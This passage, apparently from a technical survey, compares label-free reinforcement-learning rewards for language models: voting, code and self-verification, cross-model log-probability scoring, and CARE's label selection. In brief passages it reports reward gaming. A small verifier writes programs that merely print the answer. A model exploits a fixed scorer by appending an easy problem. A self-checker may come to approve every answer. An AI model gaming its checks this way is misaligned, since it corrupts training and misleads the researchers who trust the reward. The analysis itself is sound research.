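Giving a verified response five votes worked better than giving it two or ten, or than ignoring unverified responses altogether. A very large weight lets a few faulty checks determine the reward. With a verifier of half a billion parameters, the method averaged 14.3% over three benchmarks, worse than the 15.7% for plain voting. This verifier often wrote a program that just printed the response's answer, which verifies the answer whether it is right or wrong. Many of its other programs did not run.

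The method still fails when both models misread the problem in the same way. If a question asks for the number of unordered pairs and both models count ordered ones, the code will run without error but compute the wrong quantity, and the mistake will get five votes per response. Checking also requires a problem that somebody can turn into a program, so it works for logic puzzles, which a solver can check, but not for essays.

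### Self-verification

A model can also check its own answers, which helps if checking is easier than solving. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With four numbers, the solver has to find a solution among up to 7,680 combinations of order, operations and brackets. Checking a proposed solution takes three arithmetic operations.

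Reward accuracy dipped near step 200 of training and then recovered, unlike in He and colleagues' collapsed voting runs, where it fell and did not recover. A plausible reason for the difference is that a check applies to each answer separately, so one correct solution among eight can earn the reward even if the other seven agree on a mistake. The model's simple arithmetic also stays fairly reliable while its ability to search improves.

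This is encouraging, but Countdown is an unusually favourable case for self-checking. Checking a long proof can require the same understanding as writing it, and a model that misreads a question will probably misread it again when checking. Training can also weaken the check. The model could come to approve every answer, which would stop learning, or to approve a particular kind of wrong answer, which training would then reinforce.

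### Scoring responses with another model

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the reward from a frozen model of a different family. Each token earns its log-probability under this verifier:

$$r_{i,t} = \log \pi_\phi(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier, $x$ the prompt and $y_{i,<t}$ the earlier part of the response. The method then compares the responses in a group token by token. Because the families divide text into tokens differently, it matches the tokens by the characters they cover.

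Adding up the log-probabilities over a whole response shows what this kind of reward favours. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $H$ its entropy, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\phi(y)\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi) - H(\pi_\theta)$$

Maximising it therefore makes the model more like the verifier and less varied in its responses. In the limit, the model would give only the response to which the verifier assigns the highest probability.

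Gorbett and Shirazi tested instruction following, not correctness. They trained small models on prompts without answers, then had two stronger models judge pairs of responses to 805 new prompts. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. One of them won 44% against a version trained on human-style preference data, a slight loss that the paper calls a match.

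The controls help to show how much the second model adds. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the win rates over the untrained model were:

| Verifier | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A model with random weights | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| The best model from another family | 70.0% |

The other family's verdict helps, but 13 of the 20 points above an even split were available without it. A reward based on the trained model's own confidence reached 58.0%, although the paper lists the lack of such a comparison among its limitations.

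A second model can correct the first model's errors only where it doesn't make the same ones. If each model is wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9%. If they were trained on the same web pages, or trained to imitate the same larger model, both could be wrong on close to 30%. Popular misconceptions and misleadingly worded questions should cause the most overlap. Gorbett and Shirazi did not measure this overlap.

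The scoring method can also miss an error that the verifier would have avoided in its own answer. The verifier scores each token given everything before it, so a wrong step is penalised where it occurs, but the tokens after it may still be probable. Suppose a wrong response has 100 tokens, and the verifier gives the mistaken token a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.8. Its average log-probability is −0.27, so it scores higher than a correct but unusually worded response with a probability of 0.7 per token, which averages −0.36.

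Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that long training could make a model drift toward the verifier's tendencies, though they did not see this in their runs. The verifier is also a fixed scorer, like the one Zhao and colleagues' model exploited by adding an easy problem to its answers. Repeated text should be predictable to almost any verifier, and the length penalties discussed earlier would have the same drawbacks here.

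### Choosing which problems to label

Labels add the most reliable information, and Wang and colleagues try to buy as few of them as possible. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the group's advantages:

$$s = \|A - \tilde A\|$$

where $A$ is the list of advantages with the correct label and $\tilde A$ the list with the vote. For the four responses to 17 × 6 at the start of this subject, $A$ is (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and $\tilde A$ is (−1, 1, 1, −1). The gap $s$ is 3.55, close to the maximum of 4. If the vote is right, the gap is zero and a label would be wasted. If the vote is split but none of the four responses is correct, the gap is 2. The label then removes a harmful update but cannot provide a useful one, because every response earns the same reward.

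Wang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the two resulting gradients is at most

$$1 - \frac{2}{4\kappa G/s^2 - (\kappa - 1)}$$

Here $G$ is the group size, and $\kappa \ge 1$ measures how unevenly the responses influence the weights. With $\kappa = 1$, the bound is exact and gives −0.58 for the multiplication example, so the vote would push the model partly in the wrong direction. With $\kappa = 10$, the bound is 0.46, which no longer guarantees harm.

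The gap depends on the correct answer, so nobody can calculate it before buying the label. A method called CARE estimates it with two small neural networks. The first estimates whether the majority vote on each problem is right. CARE keeps the votes it rates most reliable, on 10% to 25% of the problems, and uses smaller advantages where the network is less sure. For the other problems, the second network estimates how many responses outside the majority are correct, and CARE uses that number to estimate the gap. It buys labels for the problems with the largest estimated gaps and drops the rest. Both networks learn from the labels as they arrive.

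With labels for 20% of the problems in each batch, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes plus 20% labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes plus 20% labels, chosen by the true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
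| CARE with 20% labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE recovered between 55% and 88% of the accuracy lost by replacing labels with votes. Wang and colleagues use the best checkpoint from each run, which favors plain voting because it ignores the collapse that follows.

Adding labels for randomly chosen problems to the votes barely helped. Training on those labels alone worked better than combining them with votes, so the remaining wrong votes evidently cancelled the benefit. Even choosing which problems to label by the true gap was less effective than using CARE's estimates, probably because CARE also discards more than half of the problems. Much of CARE's success therefore seems to come from removing votes.

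Accuracy increased with the budget. For the 1.7B model, CARE matched full labelling with labels for 40% of the problems and exceeded it with 80%, though the excess may be noise. On logic puzzles, the same model scored 3.6% with votes, 21.0% with CARE and 20.9% with all the labels. CARE kept no votes in that run, so its whole gain came from well-chosen labels.

A budget of 20% is still about 3,500 labels per pass through DAPO-17k. The limit applies to each batch, so two passes could require labels for as many as 40% of the problems if the second pass selects different ones. The method also cannot help with questions that nobody can answer.

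### Adding the repairs to a hidden-state reward

Zhang and colleagues trained Latent-GRPO without any of these additions, but most of them could be added to it. Abstaining would mean skipping a group unless its hidden states form one tight cluster that is well separated from the others. The skipped groups would need a weight of zero, because min-max scaling would otherwise stretch whatever differences remained. Abstaining would remove some noise, but it would not help with the invented example of five wrong responses and three right ones, where the wrong cluster is large and tight.

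Checking could change the outcome for that group. If code verified the three right responses and each counted five times in the average, the first centroid would move from 22 degrees to about 46. The reweighting would then move it to the correct responses, at around 60 degrees. A model's check of its own answers could supply the same weights if the check were reliable.

Having another model read the responses would help less. Five responses with the same wrong answer would probably form a cluster in that model's hidden states too, and the centroid would still end up in the largest cluster. A log-probability from the second model could serve as a separate weight, but it would have the weaknesses described above.

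Bought labels could mark which cluster is correct, or train a probe, as in the methods that read a frozen model. CARE comes close to this. Its networks take the last-layer hidden states at the final token of the prompt and of each response, along with response lengths and the distribution of votes, and they learn from new labels as the hidden states change. But CARE uses the hidden states to decide which votes to trust and which problems to label, and the reward comes from the votes and labels. Wang and colleagues did not test the networks without hidden states, so the lengths and vote shares may account for most of the networks' accuracy.
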